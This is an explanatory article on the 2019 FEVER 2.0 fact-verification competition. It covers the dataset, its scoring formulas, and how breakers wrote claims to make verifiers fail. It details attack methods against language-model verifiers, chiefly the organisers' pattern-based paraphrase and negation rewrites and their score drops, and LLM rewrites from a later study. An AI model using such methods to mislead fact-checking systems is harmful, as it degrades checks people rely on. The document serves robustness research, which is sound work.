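# The FEVER 2.0 build-it, break-it, fix-it shared task on fact verification (2019)

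## What was the competition, and how did its three rounds work?

FEVER 2.0 was a 2019 research competition on automated fact-checking. It tested verifiers, which are programs that take a short factual statement, search Wikipedia and decide whether the encyclopedia supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The competition had three rounds. Builders submitted verifiers, breakers then wrote statements meant to make them fail, and fixers tried to repair the verifiers. Five researchers ran it: James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos of the University of Cambridge, Oana Cocarascu of Imperial College London, and Christos Christodoulopoulos and Arpit Mittal of Amazon. They presented the results at a workshop in Hong Kong on 3 November 2019.

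FEVER stands for Fact Extraction and VERification. The name first referred to a 2018 dataset, and then also to the competitions and workshops that grew up around it. In natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), a shared task is a competition in which everyone works on the same problem with the same data and the organisers score all the entries in the same way. The first FEVER shared task, in 2018, had only builders, and the second added participants who attacked the verifiers. All the verifiers in the second task date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores describe only the technology of those years.

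### The claims and their labels

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 185,445 short statements, or claims, each with a verdict. Fifty annotators, all native speakers of American English, wrote and checked them. A writer saw one sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and turned it into claims that each stated a single fact. The writer then altered those claims by paraphrasing or negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing. Some of these changes turned a true claim into a false one, or into one that can't be settled using Wikipedia. The claims averaged 9.4 tokens (roughly, words).

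Labelling was a separate task, done by annotators who knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They chose among three labels. SUPPORTED means that sentences in Wikipedia give strong reason to believe the claim, and REFUTED means that they give strong reason to think it false. For both of these, the annotator also had to record the sentences as "evidence". NOTENOUGHINFO means that Wikipedia does not settle the matter, and it requires no evidence. For example, the organisers wanted NOTENOUGHINFO for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" unless an annotator found something more explicit than Wikipedia's description of her as a Colombian singer. Most people would take that description as a refutation, but a person can hold two citizenships.

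Different sets of evidence can each be enough to verify the same claim. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, illustrated this with the claim "Lily James has been on TV", which is SUPPORTED. One sentence on the actress's own page proves it by saying that she began her career in the British television series *Just William*. Two other sentences prove it only when combined. One, also on her page, mentions her role in the period drama series *Downton Abbey* without using the word television, and the other, on the *Downton Abbey* page, identifies it as a television series. A claim that can be verified only by combining evidence from more than one place is a multi-hop claim. These are a minority in FEVER. Thorne and colleagues counted 16.82% of claims that need more than one sentence, and 12.15% whose evidence comes from more than one page.

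Five people independently labelled each claim in a sample of about 7,500, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The dataset's creators also checked 227 examples and judged 91.2% of them right. Most of the faulty ones had the correct label but insufficient evidence. Coverage of the evidence was weaker, as the ordinary annotators found only about 72% of what expert annotators found when searching all of Wikipedia with no time limit. A verifier could therefore return a good sentence and get no credit because no annotator had recorded it.

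### How a verifier works

Most verifiers of the time split the job into stages. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, the report on the 2018 contest by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, describes three: picking documents, picking sentences within them, and deciding on a label. The first two make up retrieval. The copy of Wikipedia supplied with the claims has about 5.4 million pages, according to the *Dataset Card for "fever"* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The organisers' 2018 baseline ranked pages, and then sentences, by TF-IDF, which scores a text by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Other teams extracted names from the claim and looked for matching Wikipedia titles.

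For "Lily James has been on TV", the second method finds Lily James's page immediately, but it misses the *Downton Abbey* page because the claim never mentions the show. A system can find that page only by reading James's page first and using what it finds there to search again, and few systems in 2018 were built to do that.

The last stage is natural language inference (NLI), which decides whether the retrieved sentences support a claim, refute it or do neither. Teams trained neural networks to do this, but they differed in how they fed the sentences in. The winning team of 2018, from the University of North Carolina (UNC), joined all the retrieved sentences into one text. The runner-up, from University College London, judged the claim against each sentence separately and then merged the verdicts, which is awkward for a pair like the *Downton Abbey* one, where neither sentence proves anything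 on its own. NOTENOUGHINFO claims come with no evidence, so to train for that label, the organisers' baseline used sentences from a nearby page or from a random one.

An error early in this chain is hard to correct later. If retrieval misses the relevant sentence, the inference stage can only guess or fail to reach a verdict. Thorne and colleagues replaced one part of their baseline after another with the human annotations and concluded that selecting the evidence sentences was the hardest part of the task.

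### Label accuracy and the FEVER score

The organisers used two measures. Label accuracy is the share of claims that get the right label, whatever evidence the system returns. The FEVER score is stricter and was the one that counted for the ranking. Write *y* for the true label of a claim and *ŷ* for the system's label. Let *E₁, …, Eₖ* be the complete sets of evidence on record for the claim (for Lily James there are two, one with a single sentence and one with a pair), and let *Ê* be the sentences that the system returned. The system gets the claim right if

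*ŷ = y*, and either *y* = NOTENOUGHINFO or *Eᵢ ⊆ Ê* for at least one *i*

and then

FEVER score = (claims the system gets right) / (all claims).

The label must be correct and, unless it is NOTENOUGHINFO, the system must have returned every sentence of at least one evidence set.

Suppose a system labels the Lily James claim SUPPORTED and returns only the sentence about her part in *Downton Abbey*. The label is right, but the system scores nothing because the claim needs two sentences of evidence. Here is how the same imaginary system does on that claim and three others from the organisers' papers.

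| Claim | True label | What the system returns | Label right? | Counts towards FEVER score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily James has been on TV | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED, with half of the *Downton Abbey* pair | yes | no |
| Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | REFUTED | REFUTED, with the sentence that names Peter Yates as director | yes | yes |
| Shakira is Canadian | NOTENOUGHINFO | NOTENOUGHINFO, no evidence | yes | yes |
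| The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA | SUPPORTED | NOTENOUGHINFO, no evidence | no | no |

Its label accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and its FEVER score is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

The formula does not penalize extra, useless sentences, since it checks only whether the returned sentences include a complete set of evidence. However, the scorer counted only five sentences per claim, according to Thorne's doctoral thesis, *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (2022). Systems used the full allowance. The team that finished third in 2018 found complete evidence for 85% of the claims that needed it, but fewer than a quarter of the sentences it returned were correct evidence.

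The test sets held equal numbers of the three labels, and a NOTENOUGHINFO claim needs no evidence, so a program that gave that answer to every claim would score 33.3% on both measures. The organisers' baseline had a FEVER score of only 27.45% on the 2018 test. Scores in the low thirties therefore deserve some suspicion, and they were common in the attack round.

### Why the organisers wanted attackers

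The first contest went well by the field's usual standards. Of the 23 teams that took part, 19 beat the baseline. UNC's winning entry had a label accuracy of 68.21%, about 19 points above the baseline's 48.84%. Its FEVER score, which measures labels and evidence together, was 64.21%, about 37 points above the baseline. The larger gain on the FEVER score means that much of the progress came from finding the right sentences.

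It is harder to say what the systems had learned. To choose among candidate pages, UNC's winning system used statistics on how often people view each Wikipedia page. The organisers remarked that this "cleverly exploits a bias in the dataset", because the claims came from popular pages. The method makes sense within FEVER, but it would be useless or even harmful for checking a claim about an obscure village councillor.

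The organisers' general worry was similar. In their overview, *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) pointed to a running debate over whether language models of the day understood text or were picking up accidental cues in their training data. Such cues could easily get into FEVER. During trials, most annotators had trouble negating a claim except by adding "not", so the dataset's creators redesigned the writing interface to discourage it. If false claims contain "not" more often than true ones, a network can learn to answer REFUTED whenever the word appears, without using the evidence. A test set written by the same people in the same way has the same cues, so relying on them raises the test score.

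The worry applies to FEVER itself. Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020) observed in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation* that human annotators can leave superficial patterns in data, for instance through fatigue, and that a learning system may detect these patterns instead of doing the task. Thorne's thesis gives an example in which a model's verdict doesn't change after the evidence is edited to refute the claim.

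Claims from outside the training distribution can test whether a program relies on habits of phrasing, since such a program should make mistakes when the phrasing changes. People trying to cause those mistakes will find weaknesses faster than random sampling would. Thorne and colleagues also gave a practical reason for the testing, which was that people might use fact-checking software for sensitive purposes and ought to know beforehand where it fails.

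### Where the format came from

The three rounds come from a computer security contest called Build-it, Break-it, Fix-it, which its organisers described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016). The contest was a response to security competitions that rewarded finding holes in software but did not test whether contestants could write secure software. Small teams first wrote a program to a given specification. Other teams then looked for defects in those programs and proved each one with a test case, which the organisers checked against a reference program whose answers were correct by definition. For each proven defect, the team that found it earned points and the builders lost points, with a larger loss if the defect affected security. In the last round the builders repaired their programs, and they could win points back by showing that several reports had the same underlying cause.

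The idea reached language research in 2017 with a workshop and shared task called *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes how the event brought together linguists and language processing researchers to test whether systems cope with language outside the distribution of their training data. The FEVER organisers named this event as a forerunner and adopted the full three-round cycle for fact verification.

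In the programming contest, the reference program could determine whether a reported bug was real. No such program exists for the truth of an English sentence, so FEVER 2.0 needed people to make that judgment, and many of its rules follow from this. FEVER 2.0 also lacked the programming contest's penalty for breakers who kept reporting the same defect in different forms, so a breaker who found one trick that worked could repeat it in hundreds of claims and get credit for each one.

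### The rules of the three rounds

Builders trained their verifiers on the 2018 dataset, for the same task and with the same three labels, but submitted them differently. In 2018, a team could run its system on its own computers over a fixed list of test claims and upload the answers. In 2019, the claims that mattered did not exist until after the builders had finished, so each team submitted its system as a Docker image, a package that contains a piece of software and everything it needs to run on another computer. Every image had to provide the same web interface, so that the organisers, and through them the breakers, could send claims to any system and get answers back in the same way. The pool also included the top four systems of 2018 as reference systems.

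Breakers worked against a sandbox, a website where the organisers ran eight verifiers: three new ones from the build round, the four reference systems and the 2018 baseline. Twice a day a team could submit a sample of 50 claims and see each verifier's FEVER score on it. These scores were fairly coarse, since a single failure moved them by two percentage points. A breaker could tell that a kind of claim was causing trouble but would have had a harder time learning why any one claim did. The daily limit can't have mattered much for the older systems, because Thorne and Vlachos had already published Docker versions of the reference systems and two baselines, along with code for a simple attack of their own. A team with enough computing power could run those as often as it liked.

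A breaker's final entry was a set of up to 1,000 claims, with equal numbers for each label. Each claim came with its correct label, the evidence for that label and a note on how the team had produced it. The claims could not come from the original dataset. The balance rule matters because the FEVER score does not check evidence for NOTENOUGHINFO claims, so a set made up only of them would test whether a system can withhold a verdict but not whether it finds the right sentences. One team submitted such a set, and the organisers did not let it qualify.

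The organisers then annotated all the submitted claims by hand. A claim passed if it was grammatical, had the right label and met the guidelines of the original dataset, which for example rule out claims too vague to check. These checks mattered because the easiest way to make a verifier "fail" is to give it a garbled sentence or a claim with the wrong label. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues complained in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, a companion paper to the contest, that adversarial evaluations often ignored this problem. The share of a breaker's claims that passed was its correctness rate, which was used in both of the contest's new measures: potency, for how effectively a set of claims made systems fail, and resilience, for how well a system stood up to all the sets.

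The organisers released half of the breakers' claims to the fixers and kept the other half as a blind test. In the fix round, the original builders or a new team of dedicated fixers could use the released claims however they liked to improve a system, and the organisers then reported how much its scores had changed since the first submission. Keeping half of the claims secret guards against fixes that only memorise the released ones. This protection is limited because the hidden claims came from the same teams and methods, so a fixer who studied the released half knew what sort of trick to expect in the other.

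### Entrants, dates and the claims that remain

The organisers first published their call for papers on 10 May 2019. In the copy that the Association for Computational Linguistics posted, *The Second Workshop on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2019), they gave 19 August as the deadline for papers and said that the new shared task would follow "a Build it Break it Fix it setting", but they set no dates for the rounds. The workshop was part of EMNLP-IJCNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing.

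In their overview, Thorne and colleagues report eight systems and five adversaries, but a few pages later they report three qualifying submissions in each of the build-it and break-it rounds. Both counts are correct, because the larger ones include entries from the organisers and from the 2018 contest, and one set of claims that broke the balance rule.

| Round | Full count | New and qualifying | The rest |
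|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 8 systems | DOMLIN, CUNLP, GPLSI | the four reference systems (UNC, UCLMR, Athene, Papelo) and the 2018 baseline |
| Break | 5 sets of claims | TMLab, CUNLP, NbAuzDrLqg | the organisers' rule-based baseline, and Papelo's set, which held only NOTENOUGHINFO claims |
| Fix | 1 repaired system | CUNLP | none |

In total, five teams submitted new qualifying entries, and a sixth, Papelo, wrote claims without qualifying. Papelo and CUNLP had both competed in 2018. Only CUNLP, a group at Columbia University, entered all three rounds. No other team entered the last one, so the contest's evidence about repair comes from a single team fixing its own system. The *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) reports that the attack contest produced five system descriptions, while a further 59 teams had taken part in the original FEVER task,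 which was still open for entries.

After the contest, the breakers' claims were kept as a small dataset. Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) reported in *DeSePtion*, a later paper by the Columbia group, that it has 1,174 development claims and 1,180 blind test claims, compared with 19,998 in each of the corresponding parts of the original FEVER data. They added that it includes the organisers' own rule-based claims as well as the participants' claims. The total of 2,354 is lower than the 4,000 that three qualifying teams and the organisers' baseline would have produced at the maximum of 1,000 claims each. Either some teams submitted far fewer than the maximum or the organisers left claims out, and the overview paper doesn't give the counts by team needed to tell which.

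Hugging Face describes the FEVER 2.0 development set as 1,174 claims but lists 2,384 examples in the file, probably because the file has one row for each piece of evidence, so a claim with several evidence sentences appears several times. The original FEVER training data has a similar gap, with 311,431 examples listed on the same page for 145,449 claims.

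## How were attacks and systems scored?

The organisers scored attacks by potency and systems by resilience. Both measures use each system's FEVER score (the share of claims with the right label and complete evidence) on each breaker's claims. Potency averages these scores over the systems to give one number per breaker, while resilience averages them over the breakers to give one number per system. Both also use the correctness rate.

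### Potency

Let *a* be a breaker's set of claims, *S* the set of systems, and *f(s, a)* the FEVER score of system *s* on those claims, written as a number between 0 and 1. In their companion paper to the contest, Thorne and colleagues gave a formula for potency and used the name "raw potency" for the same formula without its correctness weight:

raw potency(*a*) = (1 / |*S*|) × Σ (1 − *f(s, a)*), with the sum running over every system *s* in *S*

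For each system, 1 − *f(s, a)* is the share of the breaker's claims that the system got wrong. The formula averages these shares across the eight systems in the contest. If the systems average a FEVER score of 30% on a set of claims, the raw potency of that set is 70%.

Raw potency measures how far systems fall below a perfect score, not below their usual score, so even ordinary claims have some potency. The FEVER scores that Thorne and colleagues list in their overview for the eight systems on the standard 2018 test average 58.3%, so that test would have a raw potency of about 41.7% if someone entered it as an attack. Only potency above that level is due to the breaker.

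A program that answers NOTENOUGHINFO to every claim has a FEVER score of 33.3% on a balanced set, so the set's raw potency against it is 66.7%. When a breaker's raw potency is higher than that, the average system scored lower than this program.

The second ingredient is the correctness rate:

*cₐ* = (claims in *a* that are grammatical, rightly labelled and within the guidelines) / (all claims in *a*)

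The guidelines exclude, for example, a claim that uses "she" in place of a person's name, since a system needs the name to search for evidence. Potency, the measure that ranked the breakers, is the product of the two:

potency(*a*) = *cₐ* × raw potency(*a*)

A set with a raw potency of 70% and a correctness rate of 80% has a potency of 56%.

### Why correctness is part of the score

Suppose a breaker mistakenly labels the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" as SUPPORTED. A system that answers REFUTED and returns the right evidence sentence is correct, but it gets no credit and the breaker's raw potency goes up. Failing on a garbled sentence doesn't show a weakness in the system either.

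The contest had real cases of this. Youngwoo Kim and James Allan of the University of Massachusetts Amherst based some of their claims on Wikipedia passages that describe a matter as unclear. *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* (Kim and Allan, 2019) gives the example "In 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved Droz-Farny line theorem". The team labelled it NOTENOUGHINFO because Wikipedia says that he stated the theorem that year but that it is not clear whether he had a proof. The organisers disagreed with the team's label on 17 of the 20 claims of this kind for which the paper gives results, and they also found eight of those 17 ungrammatical. If the organisers were right, some of the systems that these claims appeared to fool had answered correctly.

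Kim and Allan did not know the reason for the rejections, but thought the organisers might have accepted the "not clear" sentences as evidence or found evidence on other pages. Either way, the correctness rate depends on people's judgments of what a passage implies, which can reasonably differ.

Later attacks have had the same problem. Cen (2026), in *AtomEval*, had language models rewrite false FEVER claims to mislead a verifier. Each rewrite kept the original label, so it was valid only if it still made the same false statement. One original claim dated the 2007 film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, and an invalid rewrite changed the date back to 2007, the true date. A verifier that then stops answering REFUTED may be right, but the usual measure counts the change as a successful attack. Human annotators found 217 of 420 sampled rewrites invalid.

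Filtering out invalid rewrites also changed which attack ranked first in Cen's main experiment. The most successful attack before filtering, a set of stylistic rewrites by the language model Mistral-7B, fooled the verifier 55.79% of the time, but only 33.50% after filtering. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, produced rewrites that left out information, and their success rate fell only from 55.50% to 52.00%. These figures are approximate because the filter was itself a program, and it missed about four in ten of the self-contradictory rewrites in a test against human judgments.

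The correctness rate doesn't account for every unfair failure, though, because none of its three conditions requires a breaker's list of evidence to be complete. Kim and Allan tried five draft claims on seven systems in the sandbox. The systems gave the right label in 14 of the 35 cases, but they also returned the evidence on the team's list in only one of those 14. Kim and Allan noted that four of the five claims might have many other pieces of evidence. A system that found one of those instead would fail even though the claim was grammatical and correctly labelled.

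### The March 2019 proposal and the final version

The organisers changed the formulas between announcing the contest and scoring it. In their March 2019 proposal, Thorne and Vlachos planned to check every submitted claim by hand, discard those that broke the guidelines, and score the systems on the rest. They defined "potency" as the systems' average error rate on the accepted claims, and "adjusted potency" as potency multiplied by the acceptance rate (accepted claims divided by submitted claims). A system's resilience was its FEVER score on the pooled accepted claims from all breakers.

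| | March 2019 proposal | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that break the guidelines | Discarded before scoring | Not specified |
| Score for a breaker | Error rate on accepted claims × acceptance rate | Error rate × correctness rate |
| Score for a system | One FEVER score over all accepted claims, pooled | Average of its FEVER scores on each breaker's set, weighted by correctness rate |

The proposal's adjusted potency is the share of all the claims a breaker submitted that the organisers accepted as sound and a system failed on, averaged over the systems. If a breaker submits 100 claims, the organisers accept 60 and the average system fails on 30 of those, adjusted potency is 60% × 50% = 30%.

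In the final version, Thorne and colleagues kept the multiplication but did not specify whether incorrect claims are dropped before the FEVER score is calculated. This can make a large difference. For example, a breaker might submit 100 claims, 40 of them with the wrong label, and a verifier might always find the right answer and evidence.

| | Mislabelled claims stay in | Mislabelled claims are dropped |
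|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 100 | 60 |
| Claims that count as failures | 40 | 0 |
| Raw potency | 40% | 0% |
| Correctness rate | 60% | 60% |
| Potency | 24% | 0% |

If the bad claims stay in, the breaker gets a potency of 24% against a system that made no mistakes. In general, if a share *c* of the claims is correct and the rest have wrong labels, the breaker's potency against a perfect system is *c* × (1 − *c*), which peaks at 25% when half the claims are mislabelled. Multiplying by the correctness rate therefore reduces the reward for bad claims without removing it.

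In the experiments for their companion paper, Thorne and colleagues had a practical reason to leave bad claims in. They generated thousands of claims and checked only about 100 from each attack, because checking all of them would have cost too much. The sample was enough to estimate the correctness rate, but they could not discard bad claims among those they had not checked. This reason did not apply to the contest, where the organisers annotated every submission.

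### The breakers' results

The overview by Thorne and colleagues gives each breaker's correctness rate and potency. Potency is the product of correctness rate and raw potency, so dividing it by the correctness rate gives the raw potency shown in the middle column below.

| Breaker | Correctness rate (%) | Raw potency (%), calculated | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.81 | 78.8 | 66.83 |
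| CUNLP | 81.44 | 68.5 | 55.79 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.71 | 79.6 | 51.54 |
| Rule-based baseline | 82.33 | 60.3 | 49.68 |
| Papelo (did not qualify) | 91.00 | 71.2 | 64.79 |

TMLab, a team from Samsung's research institute in Poland, won. The official raw potencies that two teams published confirm the division. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019) reported 78.80% in *TMLab*, and Kim and Allan reported 79.66%.

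The correctness weight decided first place. NbAuzDrLqg's raw potency was slightly less than one percentage point higher than TMLab's, but the organisers accepted about 85% of TMLab's claims and only about 65% of NbAuzDrLqg's, so TMLab finished 15 points ahead. NbAuzDrLqg also finished behind CUNLP, whose claims caused fewer failures but were more often correct. It was less than two points above the organisers' baseline, which rewrote existing claims with hand-written text patterns.

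All three qualifying teams had a raw potency above 66.7%, so on their claims the average system did worse than a program that always answers NOTENOUGHINFO. The rule-based baseline's raw potency was below 66.7%.

Papelo's potency would have put it second if its set had qualified, but the figure isn't comparable with the others because the set contained only NOTENOUGHINFO claims. A system could fail on these only by answering SUPPORTED or REFUTED, which the eight systems did on about 71% of the claims. A program that always answers NOTENOUGHINFO would have got every claim right.

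### Did the rejected claims stay in?

The organisers appear to have included rejected claims when they calculated raw potency. TMLab submitted 155 claims, and the organisers scored the half that they kept hidden. TMLab's correctness rate of 84.81% fits 67 correct claims out of 79. Eight systems judging 79 claims give 632 verdicts, and 498 wrong verdicts would make 78.80%, the raw potency that TMLab reported. The 67 correct claims alone would give 536 verdicts, and no whole number of wrong verdicts would then make 78.80% (422 would make 78.73% and 423 would make 78.92%).

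The same calculation works for NbAuzDrLqg, which submitted 203 claims. Its correctness rate fits 66 correct claims out of 102, and 650 wrong verdicts out of 816 give its reported 79.66%. If only the 66 correct claims were counted, the nearest possible values would be 79.55% and 79.73%.

The size of the hidden test also suggests that the organisers did not remove incorrect claims. Hidey and colleagues put it at 1,180 claims. Subtracting TMLab's 79 and NbAuzDrLqg's 102 leaves 999, almost exactly half of the 2,000 claims that CUNLP and the baseline contributed between them. If the organisers had removed the incorrect ones, nearly a fifth of the CUNLP and baseline claims would be missing. The four sets add up to 2,358 claims, four more than the 2,354 in the whole FEVER 2.0 dataset, so the dataset is small mostly because two teams submitted far fewer claims than the limit of 1,000.

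This conflicts with Kim and Allan's statement that the organisers collected the accepted claims for the fixers. However, the released half has 1,174 claims, which is too many if it holds only accepted ones. It also contains claims of a type that the organisers had criticised. In their companion paper, Thorne and colleagues gave "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer" as an example of a nonsensical sentence produced by their own rules. Hugging Face's sample entry for the FEVER 2.0 data has the same form, describing someone "called Chinatown's writer".

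So the incorrect claims almost certainly stayed in, and breakers got some credit for them. TMLab's rejected claims made up 15.2% of its set, so they can account for at most 15.2 points of its 78.8% raw potency. Under the March rules, its potency would therefore have been at least 63.6%, while CUNLP's would have been between 49.9% and 68.5% and NbAuzDrLqg's between 44.4% and 64.7%. TMLab would have lost first place only if the systems had failed on nearly all of its rejected claims but on few of a rival's, which is possible but unlikely.

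CUNLP's second place is less secure. Assuming the systems failed on the same share of rejected claims from CUNLP and NbAuzDrLqg, CUNLP stays ahead only if that share is more than two thirds. The systems failed on roughly 70% to 80% of these teams' claims overall, so the share for rejected claims could easily have been above or below two thirds.

The judgments about correctness mattered at least as much. With 72 accepted claims out of 102 instead of 66, NbAuzDrLqg would have swapped places with CUNLP and finished second, and with 86 it would have won. The team submitted 34 of the disputed "not clear" claims. Kim and Allan's table covers 20 of them, apparently the ones in the released half, which would leave 14 in the scored half. Accepting six more of those would have been enough for second place.

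The table also gives a correctness rate of 60.4% (61 of 101 claims accepted), which is lower than the official rate. At that rate and with the same raw potency, the team's potency would have been about 48%, below that of the rule-based baseline. The ranking below TMLab therefore depended on a few claims.

### Resilience

A system's resilience is a weighted average of its FEVER scores on the breakers' sets. Using the same symbols, with *A* for the collection of qualifying sets:

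resilience(*s*) = Σ (*cₐ* × *f(s, a)*) / Σ *cₐ*, with both sums running over every set *a* in *A*

The numerator adds up the system's score on each set multiplied by that set's correctness rate, so a failure on a mostly correct set lowers the result more than a failure on a set full of faulty claims. The denominator is the sum of the correctness rates, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The calculation used four sets, one from each of the three qualifying teams and one from the organisers' baseline.

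The two measures use the same numbers, which makes it possible to check one against the other. Averaging resilience over all eight systems gives

mean resilience = 1 − (sum of the four potencies) / (sum of the four correctness rates) = 1 − 223.84 / 313.29 = 28.55%

The eight resilience scores that Thorne and colleagues published also average 28.55%. The formula would give 28.61% with Papelo's set included, so the match supports the organisers' statement that they left it out. It also confirms that the 2018 baseline system, by far the weakest of the eight, had the same weight as the others in every breaker's potency.

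The formula does not include the number of claims in a set, so a breaker with 79 scored claims can affect resilience as much as one with 500. The weights below are derived from the correctness rates, and the claim counts from the calculations above.

| Set | Claims in the hidden test | Share of all hidden claims | Weight in resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 7% | 27% |
| CUNLP | about 500 | 42% | 26% |
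| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 9% | 21% |
| Rule-based baseline | about 500 | 42% | 26% |

One TMLab claim counted more than six times as much as one CUNLP claim. Getting one more TMLab claim right raised a system's resilience by about a third of a percentage point.

Under the March proposal, CUNLP and the baseline would have supplied about 86% of the pooled claims, so resilience would have mostly measured how well systems handled those two attacks. The final formula prevents a breaker from dominating the result by submitting more claims, which makes sense if the aim is to test systems against different kinds of attack.

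The disadvantage is that two small sets get nearly half the weight. If a system's true score on a type of claim is 20%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is about 4.5 percentage points with 79 claims and 1.8 with 500.

The choice also lowered the systems' average score. The two small sets had the highest raw potency, and the formula gave them much more weight than they would have had based on size. Pooling all the hidden claims into one test, including the rejected ones, would have raised the average from 28.55% to about 33%.

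## What had the organisers' trial attacks already shown?

The organisers also attacked the 2018 verifiers in two experiments outside the contest. Thorne and Vlachos reported the first in March 2019 as a baseline for the coming break round. Thorne and colleagues reported the second that November in the companion paper, which compared several ways of producing adversarial claims (claims written or altered on purpose to make a verifier fail). Both experiments used altered versions of existing FEVER claims. The organisers therefore did not have to search for new evidence, since the same Wikipedia sentences usually settle both a claim and its altered version.

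### Rewriting claims with text patterns

FEVER's annotators often phrased their claims in similar ways. Thorne and Vlachos counted pairs of neighbouring words in the training claims and found "is a", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" among the most frequent. They then wrote 65 rules, each of which matches a common pattern, such as "X was directed by Y", and puts X and Y into a new sentence with less familiar phrasing.

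The organisers used three kinds of rule. The table shows them applied to the claim about *Bullitt*, which is REFUTED because Peter Yates directed the film and Phillip D'Antoni only produced it. The last example follows the organisers' template for claims about directors.

| Kind of rule | Rules | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | | Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | REFUTED |
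| Meaning-preserving rewrite | 23 | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt | REFUTED |
| Simple negation | 19 | Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | SUPPORTED |
| Complex negation (rewrite plus negation) | 23 | There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni | SUPPORTED |

Some simple negations add "definitely" or "certainly", and one turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". The results are stilted, but a human reader would easily understand most of them. The organisers did not negate NOTENOUGHINFO claims, because they would have had to search for evidence again.

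### How far the scores fell

Thorne and Vlachos applied the rules to 9,999 development claims, which builders use to tune their systems. Of these, 2,708 matched a pattern, and the rules turned them into 29,495 new claims, about eleven each. Only 15% of the new claims were NOTENOUGHINFO, so the organisers randomly discarded claims with the other two labels until all three labels were equally common.

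The organisers tested the four reference systems and two versions of the 2018 baseline. Both baselines retrieved evidence with TF-IDF, but one used a Decomposable Attention (DA) neural network to make the final judgment and the other used ESIM. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score on the claims that matched a pattern, and the second is the score on the new claims made from them. Evidence recall measures how much of the recorded evidence a system found.

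| System | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) | Evidence recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with DA | 50.5 → 39.2 | 26.9 → 18.7 | 39.1 → 35.3 |
| Baseline with ESIM | 51.3 → 39.9 | 33.2 → 21.6 | 39.1 → 35.3 |
| UNC | 71.2 → 49.2 | 68.0 → 46.3 | 75.6 → 69.7 |
| UCLMR | 77.0 → 53.8 | 71.1 → 47.7 | 84.9 → 79.6 |
| Athene | 68.0 → 38.8 | 64.0 → 34.1 | 88.9 → 86.7 |
| Papelo | 74.8 → 55.7 | 72.7 → 54.4 | 68.7 → 48.5 |

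Accuracy fell by 11 to 29 points. The baselines' accuracy fell the least, but they had already got about half of the original claims wrong, so it had less room to fall. On the new claims they scored about 39%, only six points above a program that always gives the same answer. Athene started about 17 points higher than the baselines and ended at the same level.

UCLMR's scores are probably too high, because the organisers used a version trained partly on the development claims, which included the originals of the test sentences.

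### The test with perfect evidence

To separate retrieval errors from errors of judgment, Thorne and Vlachos removed retrieval from the two baselines and gave their networks the sentences human annotators had recorded as evidence. For NOTENOUGHINFO claims, they used sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim.

Even when the networks were given perfect evidence, the rules lowered DA's accuracy from 87.9% to 68.1% and ESIM's from 86.9% to 66.9%, a drop of about 20 points each. The full baselines lost only about 11 points, probably because their poor retrieval had already made them fail on many of the original claims.

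The organisers did not run this test on the reference systems, so the evidence for them is less direct. UNC, UCLMR and Athene lost 2 to 6 points of evidence recall but 22 to 29 points of accuracy, so most of their new errors must have come from the judging stage. This fits how their retrieval worked. Most systems searched by TF-IDF or keywords, and the rules mainly reordered words and added very common ones. Every version of the claim keeps "Bullitt" and "Phillip D'Antoni", the names that lead to the right page.

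Papelo was the exception, with its recall falling from 68.7% to 48.5%. It also found pages by TF-IDF, but it chose sentences within them by natural language inference. Thorne explained in his thesis that Papelo discarded every sentence its classifier judged NOTENOUGHINFO. An unfamiliar phrasing could therefore make it discard evidence it needed. The sentences it kept were nearly all correct, with precision above 95% both before and after the attack.

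Later networks had the same weakness. Thorne's thesis repeated the perfect-evidence test with BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned from large amounts of general text before being trained on FEVER. BERT's score fell from 85.4% to 62.0% and RoBERTa's from 86.9% to 67.4%. RoBERTa's loss of 19.6 points was almost the same as DA's in 2019, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Thorne used a larger set of rules.

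### Negation and the fallback answers

Thorne and Vlachos also reported results for each kind of rule, this time without balancing the labels. The table gives the drop in label accuracy in percentage points.

| System | Meaning-preserving | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA, perfect evidence | 11.9 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
| ESIM, perfect evidence | 16.2 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| UNC | 20.7 | 21.8 | 30.8 |
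| UCLMR | 21.5 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| Athene | 28.3 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| Papelo | 15.4 | 25.7 | 39.3 |

Negation reduced performance more than rewording did for every system except Athene. Given the correct evidence, DA labelled only 48.9% of the complex negations correctly, even though the correct label was always either SUPPORTED or REFUTED.

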